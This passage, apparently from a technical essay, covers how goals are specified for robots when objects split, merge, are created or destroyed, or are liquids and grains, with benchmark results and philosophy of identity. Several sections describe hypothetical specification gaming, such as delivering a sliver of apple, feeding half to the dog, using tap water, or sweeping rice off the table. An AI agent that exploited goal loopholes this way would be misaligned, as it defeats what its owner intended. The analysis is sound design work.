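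4. When a new track appears in the backward pass, it finds the matching forward track and follows that up to one second into the future. If this leads to an object that the backward pass was already tracking, the thing probably merged into it.
5. GPT-4.1 looks at the relevant frames, rejects false alarms and corrects the timing.

The timing of splits and merges needs correcting because SAM 2 often keeps a single mask over separating objects for several frames. ATLAS therefore tends to detect splits too late. It finds merges by running backwards through the video, so it tends to detect those too early.

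The user doesn't have to point at anything, and ATLAS can follow pieces of pieces, such as the crackers from the bag.

Lam and colleagues tested ATLAS on OMNIST, a set of 97 short videos with 158 splits and 144 merges. Their *overall recall* is the share of these 302 changes for which a program gets everything right, including the time, the masks, the action and the names of the objects. ATLAS reached 36.1% (109 changes), and TubeletGraph, run separately in each direction, reached 16.2% (49 changes). 48.2% of the changes ATLAS reported were fully correct, compared with 12.2% for TubeletGraph.

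Some of the improvement comes from GPT-4.1's checks. Adding the same checks to the two-way TubeletGraph raised its recall to 23.2%, so the rest of the gain seems to come from comparing the two passes. TubeletGraph's resemblance check also caused misses. For example, a memory card doesn't look much like the camera it goes into, so the program is likely to reject the connection.

A language model can't yet do the whole task. When GPT-4.1 processed the videos and SAM 3 tracked the objects it named, the combination timed 65.2% of changes correctly, compared with 57.9% for ATLAS. But its overall recall was only 11.3%, mainly because it often failed to locate the right objects in the image.

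TIPO's 44.7 and ATLAS's 36.1 are not comparable, because they come from different videos and the ATLAS figure also requires correct names. Both methods have results on VOST-TAS, where overall recall is measured in similar ways. ATLAS gets 10.2% with SAM 2.1, while TIPO gets 1.9% with SAM 2.1 and 9.6% with SAM 3. TIPO might still suit a working robot better, because it processes frames as they arrive, at about two per second. ATLAS has to run backwards from the end of a recording, so it is better suited to checking afterwards what happened.

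### A score that rewards guessing

The VOST-TAS figures call for some caution because the benchmark's main score for finding changes is recall, which false alarms don't lower. It also checks the resulting pieces but not which object they came from. Gardenal and colleagues exposed the weakness with AlwaysPredict, a deliberately crude program that reports a split whenever a mask has more than one patch and a merge whenever two masks overlap by more than 0.5.

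| Tracker and program | Changes reported (108 are real) | Share reported at the right time | Recall for time and pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1, AlwaysPredict | 900 | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| SAM 2.1, TubeletGraph | 65 | 38.4% | 13.0% |
| SAM 3, AlwaysPredict | 569 | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| SAM 3, TubeletGraph | 38 | 29.0% | 6.5% |

AlwaysPredict has higher recall than TubeletGraph with both trackers, but more than nine in ten of its reports are wrong. VISTA's F1 penalises false alarms, so AlwaysPredict scores only 9.1 and 8.5 with the two trackers. Both scores still exceed TubeletGraph's 3.3 with SAM 3, which shows how little TubeletGraph detects when the tracker works well.

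With SAM 2.1, TIPO scores only 2.2% on the same VOST-TAS recall measure. Gardenal and colleagues attribute this to a metric that rewards tracking failures, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. TubeletGraph's reports were also correctly timed more often than TIPO's (38.4% against 23.7%), and the timing measure penalises false alarms. With SAM 3, TIPO has higher recall than TubeletGraph (12.3% against 6.5%).

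### Three conventions for labels

Even a perfect tracker would need a convention for labeling objects after they split or merge, and the benchmarks and methods use different ones.

- In **VOST**, every fragment keeps the original label, and the target is all of the fragments together.
- In **ATLAS**, the original track continues on one of the resulting objects, and anything that came out of it gets a separate track. In a merge, one object absorbs the other, whose track ends.
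- In **VISTA**, every object that results from a split or merge gets a new label, even if it looks almost the same as before.

OMNIST itself is less strict than ATLAS about this. Its tracking score cuts every track at each split or merge, so whether a label continues doesn't affect the score. Some M³-VOS videos follow another convention for merges, in which a puzzle piece keeps its own label after someone fits it into the puzzle. Lam and colleagues left 20 such videos out of their tests because ATLAS stops tracking the piece at that point.

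VISTA's convention resembles Wiggins's view that neither half of a divided amoeba is the original, but it goes much further by treating a jar as destroyed when its lid is unscrewed, which Wiggins would presumably reject.

These benchmarks don't score goals, but a programmer could easily write a goal using their labels. Suppose each order is met if at least one thing has the object's label and everything with that label is in the right place. If nothing has the label any more, the goal is void. The table assumes each tracker makes no mistakes.

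| Convention | "Dough on the tray": it tears, and only the 300 g piece arrives | "Vase on the shelf": it stays there, but a chip falls to the floor | "Puzzle piece on the table": it is now part of a puzzle on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOST | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
| ATLAS | Met if the original track follows the 300 g piece, otherwise unmet | Met if the original track stays with the vase | Void |
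| VISTA | Void | Void | Void |

Each convention gives an odd answer in at least one case. Under VOST's convention, the vase isn't on the shelf if a chip of it is on the floor. Under the convention in ATLAS, the same delivery of dough can pass or fail depending on which piece SAM 2 tracks. VISTA's convention makes all three orders void, although most people would say the vase is on the shelf and the puzzle piece is on the table.

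Merging also covers more here than it does for dough. Lam and colleagues borrow Spelke's principle of cohesion, so things merge when they start to move as one connected whole. Gardenal and colleagues similarly count everything that would come along when someone picks a thing up as part of one object. They exclude contact that lasts only as long as a hand is holding something, so two people shaking hands don't become one object. But sunglasses merge with their case when someone puts them in it. Under VISTA's convention, the sunglasses then lose their own label, so a robot told to bring them would have nothing to look for, even though their owner would probably be happy to get them in the case.

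### What a state graph gives a goal

A state graph makes the choice of label less important. In TIPO's version, each entry is one object in one frame, with its mask and name, and links connect it to entries in the next frame. Two or more links out of an entry mean a split, and two or more into an entry mean a merge. Links lead from the 500 g lump of dough to both the 300 g piece and the 200 g piece, whatever their labels. Whoever writes the goal can then choose whether it covers one piece or all of them, instead of leaving that to the tracker's labels.

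The graph also records history that a single image doesn't show. A replacement vase has no link to the one that broke, even if the two look identical. If "the largest piece" means the larger part at each tear, the links show which piece tore from which.

However, a graph doesn't show which pieces matter or how much of the original each one contains. Masks measure visible area, so a flattened 200 g piece of dough can cover more pixels than a round 300 g one. The robot would need scales or an estimate of volume to determine how much of the dough had arrived.

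Merges can also make the links misleading. One VISTA video shows someone putting a memory card and a battery into a digital camera. If they later took the battery out, the links would run from the card to the loaded camera and from the camera to the battery. The graph would then show the battery as coming from the card, although no part of it did. A robot told to bring everything that came from the card might bring the battery and the camera as well. To avoid this, it would need a record of which parts went into the camera and which came out.

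Some changes don't appear in the graph. Lam and colleagues note that ATLAS doesn't detect melting or deformation, because neither produces a new track. A hairline crack leaves the vase in one piece, so the graph would show the same vase before and after.

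## Writing goals for objects that are created, destroyed or assembled

After an event, a state graph records what an object turned into. But someone who orders a sliced apple or a flat-pack table has to refer to the slices or the table before they exist, and a robot that plans ahead has to predict them. The usual languages for writing such goals make this awkward.

### Why a fixed list of objects isn't enough

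Much planning research uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the available actions and the goal. An action can make facts true or false, but it can't add objects to the list or remove them.

Suppose the list of objects contains apple_1, a board, a plate and a knife. On(apple_1, board) is true at the start, and the goal is On(apple_1, plate). If the robot slices the apple, the action can make Sliced(apple_1) true, but apple_1 is still a single object. If one half then lands on the plate and the other on the floor, neither "true" nor "false" is a good value for On(apple_1, plate). If the language did let slicing replace apple_1 with half_1 and half_2, the goal would refer to an object that no longer exists.

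The traditional workaround is to list the halves from the start and mark them as not yet real. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) mentions an older planning problem, Settlers, that does this for vehicles by labelling some as "potential". But someone must guess how many objects the plan will need. If the robot may halve every piece *k* times, the list needs 2^(*k*+1) − 1 names, which is 15 for three rounds of cutting and 2,047 for ten. Unused names also slow the search.

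### Three repairs and how to exploit them

Let D(*x*) mean that *x* is apple_1 or a piece that came from it, after any number of cuts. The goal can then cover the pieces in at least three ways. The table assumes a 180 g apple.

| What must be on the plate | In logic | A plan that exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Some descendant | ∃*x* (D(*x*) ∧ On(*x*, plate)) | Cut off a 2 g sliver and deliver only that |
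| Every descendant | ∀*x* (D(*x*) → On(*x*, plate)) | Put one half on the plate and feed the other to the dog |
| A given amount | The pieces with D(*x*) ∧ On(*x*, plate) weigh at least 170 g | Grate the apple onto the plate |

The dog plan works because "every" covers only things that still exist, and the eaten half doesn't. Requiring the goal to cover every descendant, with a total weight of at least 170 g, rules out the dog and the sliver but not the grater. A minimum of 40 g per piece would rule out the grater, but an uncut apple would still pass, so an order for slices must also require at least two pieces. The resulting goal has four conditions and still rejects eight thin wedges, which are a sensible way to cut the apple.

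### How BEHAVIOR-1K refers to things that don't exist yet

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities. Most were chosen by asking 1,461 people what they would like robots to do. Each activity has starting conditions and a goal written in the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), whose way of describing states comes from PDDL.

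BDDL originally had the same fixed list of objects. Li and colleagues added a marker, *future*, for objects that the goal requires but that don't exist at the start. For example, a definition can list half_apple_1, mark it as future and require it to be on the plate at the end. Another marker, *real*, is true of objects that exist. In OmniGibson, the benchmark's simulator, the name half_apple_1 refers to nothing until a suitable object "becomes real", according to the documentation of its *bddl_utils*.

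A future object can't appear in any other starting condition, so the starting conditions can't require half_apple_1 to come from apple_1. This doesn't matter in a kitchen with one apple. If there are two, and the owner wanted to save one for a photograph, a robot could slice the wrong apple and still produce the right kind of half.

The halves come from *transition rules*, which replace some objects with others when certain conditions hold. According to OmniGibson's *Transition Rules*, when an active slicing tool touches a sliceable object, the simulator replaces the object with two halves. Similarly, a mixing rule replaces strawberries, ice, lemon juice and agave in a blender with a smoothie. Li and colleagues use these rules where the real physics is too hard to simulate.

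Cooking a single piece of food, by contrast, changes only its label. A chicken leg becomes "cooked" at 74°C and is still the same chicken leg. A goal can therefore refer to the same chicken leg from the refrigerator to the plate, but it can't refer to a strawberry after it has been blended into a smoothie. The benchmark's rules in effect determine which changes each kind of thing survives, the role Wiggins gave to sortals.

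For substances, Li and colleagues used a cruder rule that allowed only one instance of each per activity. Without this rule, a robot could fill a glass with juice from two bottles and still fail, because neither bottle's juice filled the glass by itself. But the rule also means a goal can't require some of the orange juice to be cold and the rest warm.

BDDL is more flexible about which countable object goes where. In an example from *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), the goal pairs two apples with two jars, and the robot can put either apple in either jar. But BDDL describes only the final state, as *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) points out, so a robot that also slices three other apples along the way can still meet the goal. *LIBERO-Safety* adds explicit safety constraints to the language.

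### What the robots can do

BEHAVIOR runs an annual contest on some of these activities. The main measure, the Q-score, is the fraction of goal conditions an attempt meets, as Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. If a goal can be met in several ways, the attempt is scored against the one it matches best, according to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

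The 2025 winner averaged 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts over 50 tasks. The 2026 winner averaged 0.683 and fully completed 48.2% over 100 tasks, with less time for each. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up, which completed 41.2%, and lists results by task from the team's own tests, with 30 attempts per task.

| Task | Fully completed | Average Q-score |
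|---|---|---|
| Chop an onion | 47% | 0.67 |
| Slice vegetables | 40% | 0.62 |
| Halve an egg | 33% | 0.57 |
| Make cabinet doors | 13% | 0.13 |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 7% | 0.07 |
| Chop wood | 3% | 0.35 |
| All 100 tasks | 41% | 0.61 |

The kitchen cutting tasks are close to the average, so turning one object into two isn't especially hard for this robot. It did much worse with the camera and the cabinet doors. The Q-score on those two tasks equals the completion rate, so failed attempts received no partial credit. With the wood, the robot typically met about a third of the conditions and then got stuck.

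Scores on published test cases can overstate a system's performance. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that A²-MEAS completed 45.4% of its attempts on the public cases. He and colleagues list an entry of the same name at 32.0% on the private cases, though the two versions may differ.

None of these figures measure whether a robot understands which apple its owner meant. The policy that Larchenko and colleagues trained imitates human demonstrations and receives a learned code for each task instead of the goal itself. For 14 tasks they handed control to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained policy. Such an agent could presumably reason about an ambiguous order, but the contest would still score it against the single interpretation in the BDDL definition.

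### Letting a plan create and remove objects

Corrêa and colleagues changed the planning language itself. Their extension of PDDL has two new kinds of effect, one that creates an object and one that removes it. A slicing action could then look like this:

slice(*x*): remove *x*; create *y* and *z*; make Half(*y*) and Half(*z*) true

When an object disappears in this system, every fact that mentions it disappears too, so we can't use a fact such as From(*y*, *x*) to record where the halves came from.

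The way Corrêa and colleagues handle names suggests an alternative. In standard logic a name must refer to something, so they replace each object's name in a goal with a property that exactly one object has at the start. The goal On(apple_1, plate) becomes "something has the property Apple1 and is on the plate", which is false once the apple is gone. A designer could let the slicing action pass the property on to both halves, so that the same goal would mean at least one piece of the apple is on the plate. A stricter goal would require everything with the property to be on the plate.

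Without that inheritance, prohibitions are easy to evade. "Apple_1 is not on the floor" is true whenever apple_1 doesn't exist, so a robot told to keep the apple off the floor could slice it and drop both halves without violating the goal.

Creating objects also affects whether a planner can determine that a goal is impossible. With a fixed list of objects, there are finitely many states to check, so planning is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, as *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains. Once actions can create objects, no such algorithm exists. Corrêa and colleagues prove this by building planning problems that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each memory cell is an object, and an action adds a cell whenever the machine needs one. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, and no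 algorithm can determine that for every machine.

The problem is still *semi-decidable*. A planner that tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there isn't. Limiting either the length of the plan or the number of objects that can exist at once makes the problem decidable. For the apple, a designer could forbid pieces under 10 g, so that 180 g of apple never becomes more than 18 pieces.

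Planners often save time by first solving an easier problem in which actions never make any fact false. Corrêa shows in *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* that even this easier problem is undecidable when actions can create objects.

In practice, speed may matter more than decidability. Corrêa and colleagues tested their extension on 75 problems against versions that listed every object in advance. With a search method that favours novel states, the planner solved 46 problems using object creation and 42 using the lists. With plain breadth-first search, it solved 11 using creation and 19 using the lists. The novelty search also tended to create as few objects as possible. In a delivery problem where it could buy trucks, it sometimes found plans of more than 100 steps when the best plan had 10.

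One of their techniques keeps the number of names finite by letting the planner give a new object the name of one it has removed. In their example, a reader with limited shelf space donates one book and buys another, and the planner doesn't need to tell the books apart. Reusing names would be risky for goals about particular objects. If a separate program had stored the goal "object 3 is on the shelf", a new book named object 3 could satisfy it after the original object 3, the owner's favourite, had been donated.

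### Cracking an egg in logic

In all these systems, the designer decides what a cut produces. Researchers in commonsense logic had earlier tried to derive such results from general knowledge. In *The Egg Cracking Problem* (Chavez, 2001), a cook knocks a raw egg against a glass bowl so that the shell cracks in half, then holds it over the bowl and separates the halves. A solution is a set of axioms that imply that the contents end up in the bowl. Ideally, the axioms also imply what happens if the cook strikes much too fast or too slowly. *Problem Page* (Miller and Morgenstern) explains that researchers took up problems like this because toy ones, such as stacking blocks, can hide the interesting difficulties.

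Morgenstern (2001), in *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems*, set out axioms for how to properly crack an egg and get its contents into a bowl, assuming a competent cook. Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, used the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions in which facts stay true until an event changes them. The reasoner normally assumes that only the known events occur. This assumption is needed to prove that the bowl is still under the egg when the shell opens.

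Breaking an egg raises the same difficulty as the apple example. Ordinary logic has one fixed collection of objects for all times, so the half-shells must belong to it before the cook picks up the egg. Whoever writes the axioms can treat the halves as parts that the shell always had, but must then specify which parts those are, and a shell can crack along countless different lines. Alternatively, they can give each half a property such as "exists now" that becomes true when the shell cracks, much like BDDL's *future* and *real*.

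Shanahan also asked how a robot could connect the symbols in such a theory to its own senses. BEHAVIOR-1K avoids most of this difficulty because its slicing rule requires only contact with an active tool. The rule is far easier to write than the axioms, but it can't predict that a clumsy blow will leave bits of shell in the bowl.

*Learning a Causal Transition Model for Object Cutting* presents a method that learns from human demonstrations how pieces divide into fragments. It represents these divisions as a grammar, similar to the rules that divide a sentence into phrases. To plan, the method searches for a tree of cuts that ends in the desired fragments. This tree could also serve as a state graph.

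### A table as parts or as a whole

Building a table raises the opposite problem, because the parts exist when the order arrives and the table doesn't. Suppose the table has a top, four legs and eight screws. One way to write the goal is as relations among the parts:

Attached(leg_1, top) ∧ … ∧ Attached(leg_4, top) ∧ In(screw_1, hole_1) ∧ … ∧ In(screw_8, hole_8)

A goal to assemble a table can be written in terms of the table's parts. This adds no new object, so a language with a fixed list of objects can express it. The goal can also treat the table as a new object, table_1, which a rule creates when the last part is in place. BEHAVIOR-1K has an "assembleable" property for things such as desks and tables.

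The relations can also specify kinds of parts instead of particular ones, for instance by requiring that each hole contain some screw of the right size. Corrêa and colleagues describe methods that go further and replace interchangeable objects with a count. This works well for eight identical screws but not for trucks, because each truck may be in a different place with different cargo.

The table below compares three versions of the order "have the table standing in the dining room". The entries for the version with a new whole are based on the assumption that removing one screw leaves table_1 in existence, removing the legs destroys it, and rebuilding creates table_2.

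| What happens after assembly | Particular parts, correctly joined | Parts of the right kinds, correctly joined | The whole, table_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces a screw with an identical one | Unmet | Met | Met |
| Someone dismantles the table and stacks the boards | Unmet, but the robot can fix it | Unmet, but the robot can fix it | Unmet for good |
| Someone rebuilds it from the same parts | Met | Met | Unmet |
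| Someone swaps it for an identical table | Unmet | Met | Unmet |

The particular-parts version is too strict about the screw, and a robot that follows it might search the bin for the old one. The version with table_1 seems better until someone moves house. It also depends heavily on the rule for when the table stops existing. If the rule requires all eight screws at every moment, then changing one screw destroys table_1 and creates table_2, and the owner's instructions about "the table" no longer apply to anything. The simulator must have a rule for this before any part is replaced, although philosophers could leave the same question open for the ship of Theseus.

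The choice also affects partial credit. If a Q-score counted the twelve relations equally, a robot that attached every leg but left out one screw would score 11/12, or about 0.92. One that attached only three legs, with their six screws, would score 9/12, or 0.75, even though its table would fall over. If the goal only requires that table_1 exists, both robots score 0. This is arguably fair for the three-legged table, but it gives a learning robot little information about what to improve.

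Some orders require describing the table both as a whole and as parts. "Carry the table to the window" is simplest if the table is a single object, while "don't scratch the oak top" requires the top to keep its own entry after assembly. A designer can keep entries for the whole and the parts, linked by a "part of" relation. If the owner plans to rebuild the table after dismantling it, it makes sense to keep table_1 on the list and mark it "in pieces", a temporary state. The rebuilt table is then still table_1, and the order to have it in the dining room can be met again.

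Half-built objects need a looser rule for what their names refer to. Li and colleagues say that their *future* marker was partly inspired by work in which the reference of "the wall" keeps updating as a builder adds blocks. Someone can then say "make the wall a bit higher" after three rows, before the wall is finished. The rule must still specify how many blocks the builder can remove before what remains no longer counts as a wall.

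## Liquids and grains: goals stated as amounts in places

A robot can name each block in a wall individually, but not each drop in a jug of water. An order such as "move the water to the bowl" therefore has at least two readings. It may refer to a particular portion of water, wherever it goes, or only to how much water ends up in the bowl.

Stuff such as sand or water doesn't raise some of the problems that objects do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) points out that destroying a sandcastle leaves one fewer thing in the world but no less sand. Half of a large portion of water is also still water, so pouring a jug of it into two glasses doesn't raise the question of whether the water still exists, though it can be hard to say which water is which.

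### The same water or the same amount

The philosopher Helen Cartwright used "quantity" to mean a particular portion of stuff. In this sense, two full litre bottles hold the same amount of water but different quantities. A quantity of water can scatter and remain the same quantity, but it can't gain or lose any water. It is like Locke's mass of atoms, except that Locke's atoms have to stay joined.

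*Mass, Quantity and Amount* argues that quantities are physical objects with their own identity conditions, and that words like "water" are therefore sortals after all. Henry Laycock, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions*, is more cautious and doubts that the idea of summing parts applies to matter at all.

In "Ontology for Liquids", the AI researcher Patrick Hayes tried to write down in logic what everyone knows about liquids. He represented both pieces of liquid, which keep their identity as they move, and contained spaces, such as the inside of a cup, which can hold different liquid at different times. "The coffee in the cup" can then mean whatever coffee is in that space.

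| What happens | The same portion | Whatever is in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| A river flows for an hour | The water that was under the bridge is now downstream | There is still water under the bridge |
| Someone drinks a glass of water and refills it | The glass holds different water | The glass is full, as before |
| A glass of water spills | All the water still exists, on the floor | The glass is empty |

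Hayes thought that commonsense reasoning needs to track both the liquid in a given place and a particular body of liquid as it moves. An engineer keeping a river two metres deep can ignore where the water came from, but predicting where a factory's waste will be tomorrow requires following the water that passed the factory. *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) later set out a logical theory that can be used to prove that liquid will get from one container to another, given only a rough description of the containers' shapes and movements.

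The place reading is usually much easier for a robot to check, because a scale under the bowl is enough. In *GOATS* (2023), for example, a robot learns to scoop water, and its goal is a position for the container and an amount of water inside it.

### Pouring to a target

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVLA*, trained a robot to pick up a coffee pot, pour out 100, 200 or 300 g of water and put the pot down, without a scale. During a steady pour, the camera image at 120 g can look almost the same as the image at 180 g. The robot therefore keeps a running total:

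1. It estimates the current flow, in grams per second, from its cameras, its joint positions and the force on its wrist.
2. It adds up the flow to estimate how much water has left the pot.
3. It predicts how much more will run out while it tips the pot back.
4. It starts tipping back when the sum of these two amounts reaches the target.

If the target is 200 g and the robot predicts that another 5 g will run out, it stops at an estimated 195 g. The mean error was 7.0, 13.8 and 18.7 g for the three targets, an average of 13.1 g. Without the prediction in step 3, the average rose to 19.1 g. A standard robot policy with no explicit estimate of the amount had an average error of 66.6 g, and nearly doubling its training demonstrations didn't reduce the error.

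The robot completed the task and came within 10% of the target in 53.7% of its 123 attempts. In 39 of the 57 failures, it didn't get hold of the pot, so measuring the amount was not the main obstacle, at least for water from this pot. Yang and colleagues trained separate models for other liquids and containers. With a wide-mouthed kettle, the mean error was 35 g at 200 g and 51 g at 400 g.

A robot can also plan the whole pour in advance. Tretiakov, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FORM*, had a robot make one trial pour of glycerol while a camera tracked the rising liquid. The robot used this to work out the glycerol's viscosity, then simulated different tilts of the cup and chose the one that brought the received volume closest to the target. For each of six targets from 60 to 160 mL, the mean of five pours was within 3.8 mL of the target. Single pours may have missed by more, since overpours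 and underpours cancel out in a mean.

Cameras work best when the liquid is easy to see. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) reports measuring how full a container was to within about 1%, but the water was dyed and the container transparent. For clear water, *RadarEye* (2026) uses radar to find the height of the surface, with a median error of 0.35 cm. In straight-sided containers, that error is about 13 mL for a glass 7 cm across and 110 mL for a bowl 20 cm across. If the goal is stated as a volume, the robot therefore also needs the container's shape.

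### Fractions, spills and tolerances

Simulations usually score pouring by the fraction of the water that ends up in the target cup. *SoftGym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a set of water, rope and cloth tasks for testing learning methods, uses this fraction as the reward in its basic pouring task. A cup-carrying task adds a penalty for the fraction spilled, and a harder pouring task requires a specific amount.

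Suppose two robots each have to pour 500 mL from a jug into a bowl. One is quick and spills a little, while the other is careful and leaves more in the jug.

| | Quick robot | Careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| In the bowl | 460 mL | 455 mL |
| On the table | 15 mL | 0 mL |
| Still in the jug | 25 mL | 45 mL |
| Fraction in the bowl | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Fraction in the bowl, minus twice the fraction spilled | 0.86 | 0.91 |
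| "At least 90% in the bowl" | Met | Met |
| "At least 95% in the bowl" | Unmet | Unmet |

The quick robot wins if only the fraction of water in the bowl counts. With a spill penalty, the careful robot wins once the penalty for each spilled millilitre is more than a third of the reward for each delivered millilitre. Some penalty makes sense, because the robot can still pour the water left in the jug but can't easily recover what it spilled on the table.

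A tolerance can be a percentage or a fixed amount, and the choice matters most for small targets. *SCU-Hand with Integrated Single-Sheet Valve* (Takahashi and Nakajima, 2025) describes a robotic hand that dispenses powder. The hand came within 2 mg of the target in 80% of trials, for targets from 20 mg to 3 g. An error of 2 mg is 10% of the smallest target but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The fraction of the water in the bowl is also the wrong score for an order such as "pour me 200 mL", since the robot would maximize it by emptying the jug. "Between 180 and 220 mL in the bowl" works better, but it doesn't specify where the water must come from.

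In the basic SoftGym pouring task, all the water starts in one cup, so a goal stated as an amount can be met only with that cup's water. In a kitchen with a tap, a robot told to get 500 mL of water into a bowl could fill it from the tap instead of from the jug it was meant to pour. Requiring the jug to end up empty doesn't prevent this, because the robot could pour the jug's water down the sink and still use the tap.

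The designer can close this loophole without tracking any particular water, by having the robot measure amounts everywhere that water could enter or leave. Over a short time, the amount of water in a place changes only by what flows in and out. If the jug has lost 500 mL, the bowl has gained 500 mL, the tap and drain have stayed dry and there is no other water around, then the water in the bowl came from the jug.

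### Piles as amounts per square

Grains are in some ways like separate objects and in others like a continuous material. Someone could count the beans on a table, but rarely wants to. A robot can instead divide the table into squares and record the amount in each, which gives a density over the table. The goal is then another density, or a region where all the grains should be.

Kreis, Mosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Shaping of Granular Media Using Reinforcement Learning*, used the height of the sand in squares 1 cm wide. Their robot arm learned to dig hollows of a given shape in flat sand. In simulation, the finished hollows were off by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 4.8 mm for a planned back-and-forth sweep and 6.0 mm for a policy that hardly touched the sand. The distance that the robot learned to reduce was:

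error = average over squares of |goal height − min(starting height, current height)|

Because of the minimum, sand above the starting level doesn't count. Suppose the sand starts at 60 mm and the goal for one square is 40 mm. The error for that square is 20 mm whether the robot leaves it alone or heaps it up to 90 mm. This is reasonable for digging, because the sand has to go somewhere. But if the owner wanted a hole in an otherwise flat sandpit, the measure wouldn't count the heap beside the hole.

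Liu, Li and Hauser (2025), in *Localized Graph-Based Neural Dynamics Models for Terrain Manipulation*, also use a height map as the goal, for a robot that scoops, pushes and dumps soil. Their model represents soil as particles that each stand for a small volume, so whatever the robot digs up must reappear somewhere else. Because nobody can track individual particles in real soil, Liu and colleagues train the model by comparing the whole predicted point cloud with the whole observed one.

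*Neural Field Dynamics Model for Granular Object Piles Manipulation* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) scores how well a robot has gathered grains in one region. It multiplies the density in each square by that square's distance from the region and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. Suppose 100 g of rice is on a table, with 70 g in the region, 20 g lying 5 cm away and 10 g 30 cm away. The score is 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 400.

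| Next push | Cost | Share in the region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 70% |
| Moves the near 20 g into the region | 300 | 90% |
| Moves the far 10 g to 5 cm away | 150 | 70% |

A robot that plans one push at a time would move the far rice to minimise the cost, but the near rice to maximise the share in the region. Xue and colleagues report both measures. Partial progress lowers the cost, which helps the robot plan, while the share is closer to what the owner wants.

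Swapping two similar grains changes neither number, so both criteria are identity-free. So is the score in *Differentiable Skill Optimisation for Powder Manipulation in Laboratory Automation* (2025), which sums every particle's distance from a target point.

The robot doesn't need the same level of detail throughout the task. *Dynamic-Resolution Model Learning for Object Pile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) represents a pile as a limited number of points and lets the robot choose how many before each push. A few points are enough to show stray pieces far from the target, but matching the edge of a nearly finished shape takes more. In simulation, choosing the number before each push almost always worked better than keeping it fixed. A model with 100 points was more detailed but so slow that the robot rarely found a good plan in time.

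The robot takes a new image after each push and picks new points, so the points before a push don't correspond to specific points after it. It can still push almonds into the shape of a letter. To sort coffee beans from candy, it needs to know which pieces are beans, but it doesn't need to tell one bean from another.

All of these goals depend on how the designer handles lost material. *Optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, requires the two to have equal totals, as *On the Convergence of Density-Based Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Non-Uniform Area Coverage* (2025) explains. If 5 g of the rice falls off the table, the robot can't reach a goal density that totals 100 g. Measuring the share against the original 100 g is safer than scaling the goal down to the rice that remains, because with a scaled-down goal the robot could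 sweep half the rice onto the floor, gather the rest neatly and get a full score.

### When the right amount isn't enough

When we state a goal as an amount of a material, we assume that every gram is interchangeable and that the material can be measured separately from whatever else is there. Either assumption can be wrong.

Dissolving a substance makes it hard to see. If a robot stirs 10 g of salt into 200 g of water, a camera can't detect the salt, but the solution weighs 210 g. Volume is less reliable than weight because the volumes of mixed liquids don't always add up. For example, 50 mL of water and 50 mL of pure alcohol make only about 96 mL.

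**Evaporation** removes some ingredients and leaves others. Suppose an aquarium holds 100 kg of sea water with 3.5 kg of salt, and 5 kg of water evaporates. A robot told to keep 100 kg of sea water in the tank might add 5 kg from a bucket of sea water. The total would be right, but the tank would then hold 3.675 kg of salt. To restore the original mixture, the robot has to add fresh water, so it needs separate targets for salt and water.

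Mixing can also produce a stuff that can stop existing while its ingredients remain. Nicolas (2021) uses the example of lemonade, and discusses David Barnett's argument that a portion of a mixture can't be just the sum of the portions that went into it. If someone separated the lemonade back into lemon juice, water and sugar, the ingredients would still exist but the lemonade wouldn't. A robot told to bring the lemonade would fail if it brought the right weights of the three ingredients in separate jars.

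For some mixtures, a property of the result is a better goal than a list of amounts. The laboratory robot in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) mixes coloured liquids to match a target such as grass green. The green target came from ten reference samples of yellow, blue and water in the ratio 5:2:3, and the tolerance was based on how much those samples varied. Any other recipe that produced the same colour would also meet the goal, which is acceptable for paint but not for medicine.

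**Contamination** can ruin a material without noticeably changing its amount. If 1 mL of bleach gets into 500 mL of drinking water, 99.8% of the liquid is still water. The robot needs a limit on other substances and a sensor that can detect them. *Push-Wiper* (2026), a method for robotic cleaning, reduces the camera image to a map of stained and clean areas. This helps the robot gather many kinds of stain, but the map alone can't show that one kind shouldn't touch the others.

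The **origin** of a liquid sometimes matters more than anything measurable in the container. If a robot swaps two patients' blood samples, both tubes still hold 5 mL of blood, but each patient may get the wrong diagnosis. Laboratories avoid this by sealing the blood in a labelled tube and tracking the tube. In Hayes's terms, they use a contained space to track a piece of liquid, which works as long as nobody opens the tube and changes its contents.

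### Roman law on mixtures

The emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook that received the force of law in 533, contains rules for three kinds of dispute over mixed goods.

- **Liquids:** If two people's wine runs together, they own all of it in common, whether they agreed to the mixing or it happened by accident. The same rule applies to molten metals, and to different liquids that combine into something new, such as wine and honey.
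- **Grain:** If two people agree to mix their grain, they own the heap in common. If the grain mixes by accident, or one of them mixes it without asking, each still owns the grains that were theirs, because every grain still exists separately.
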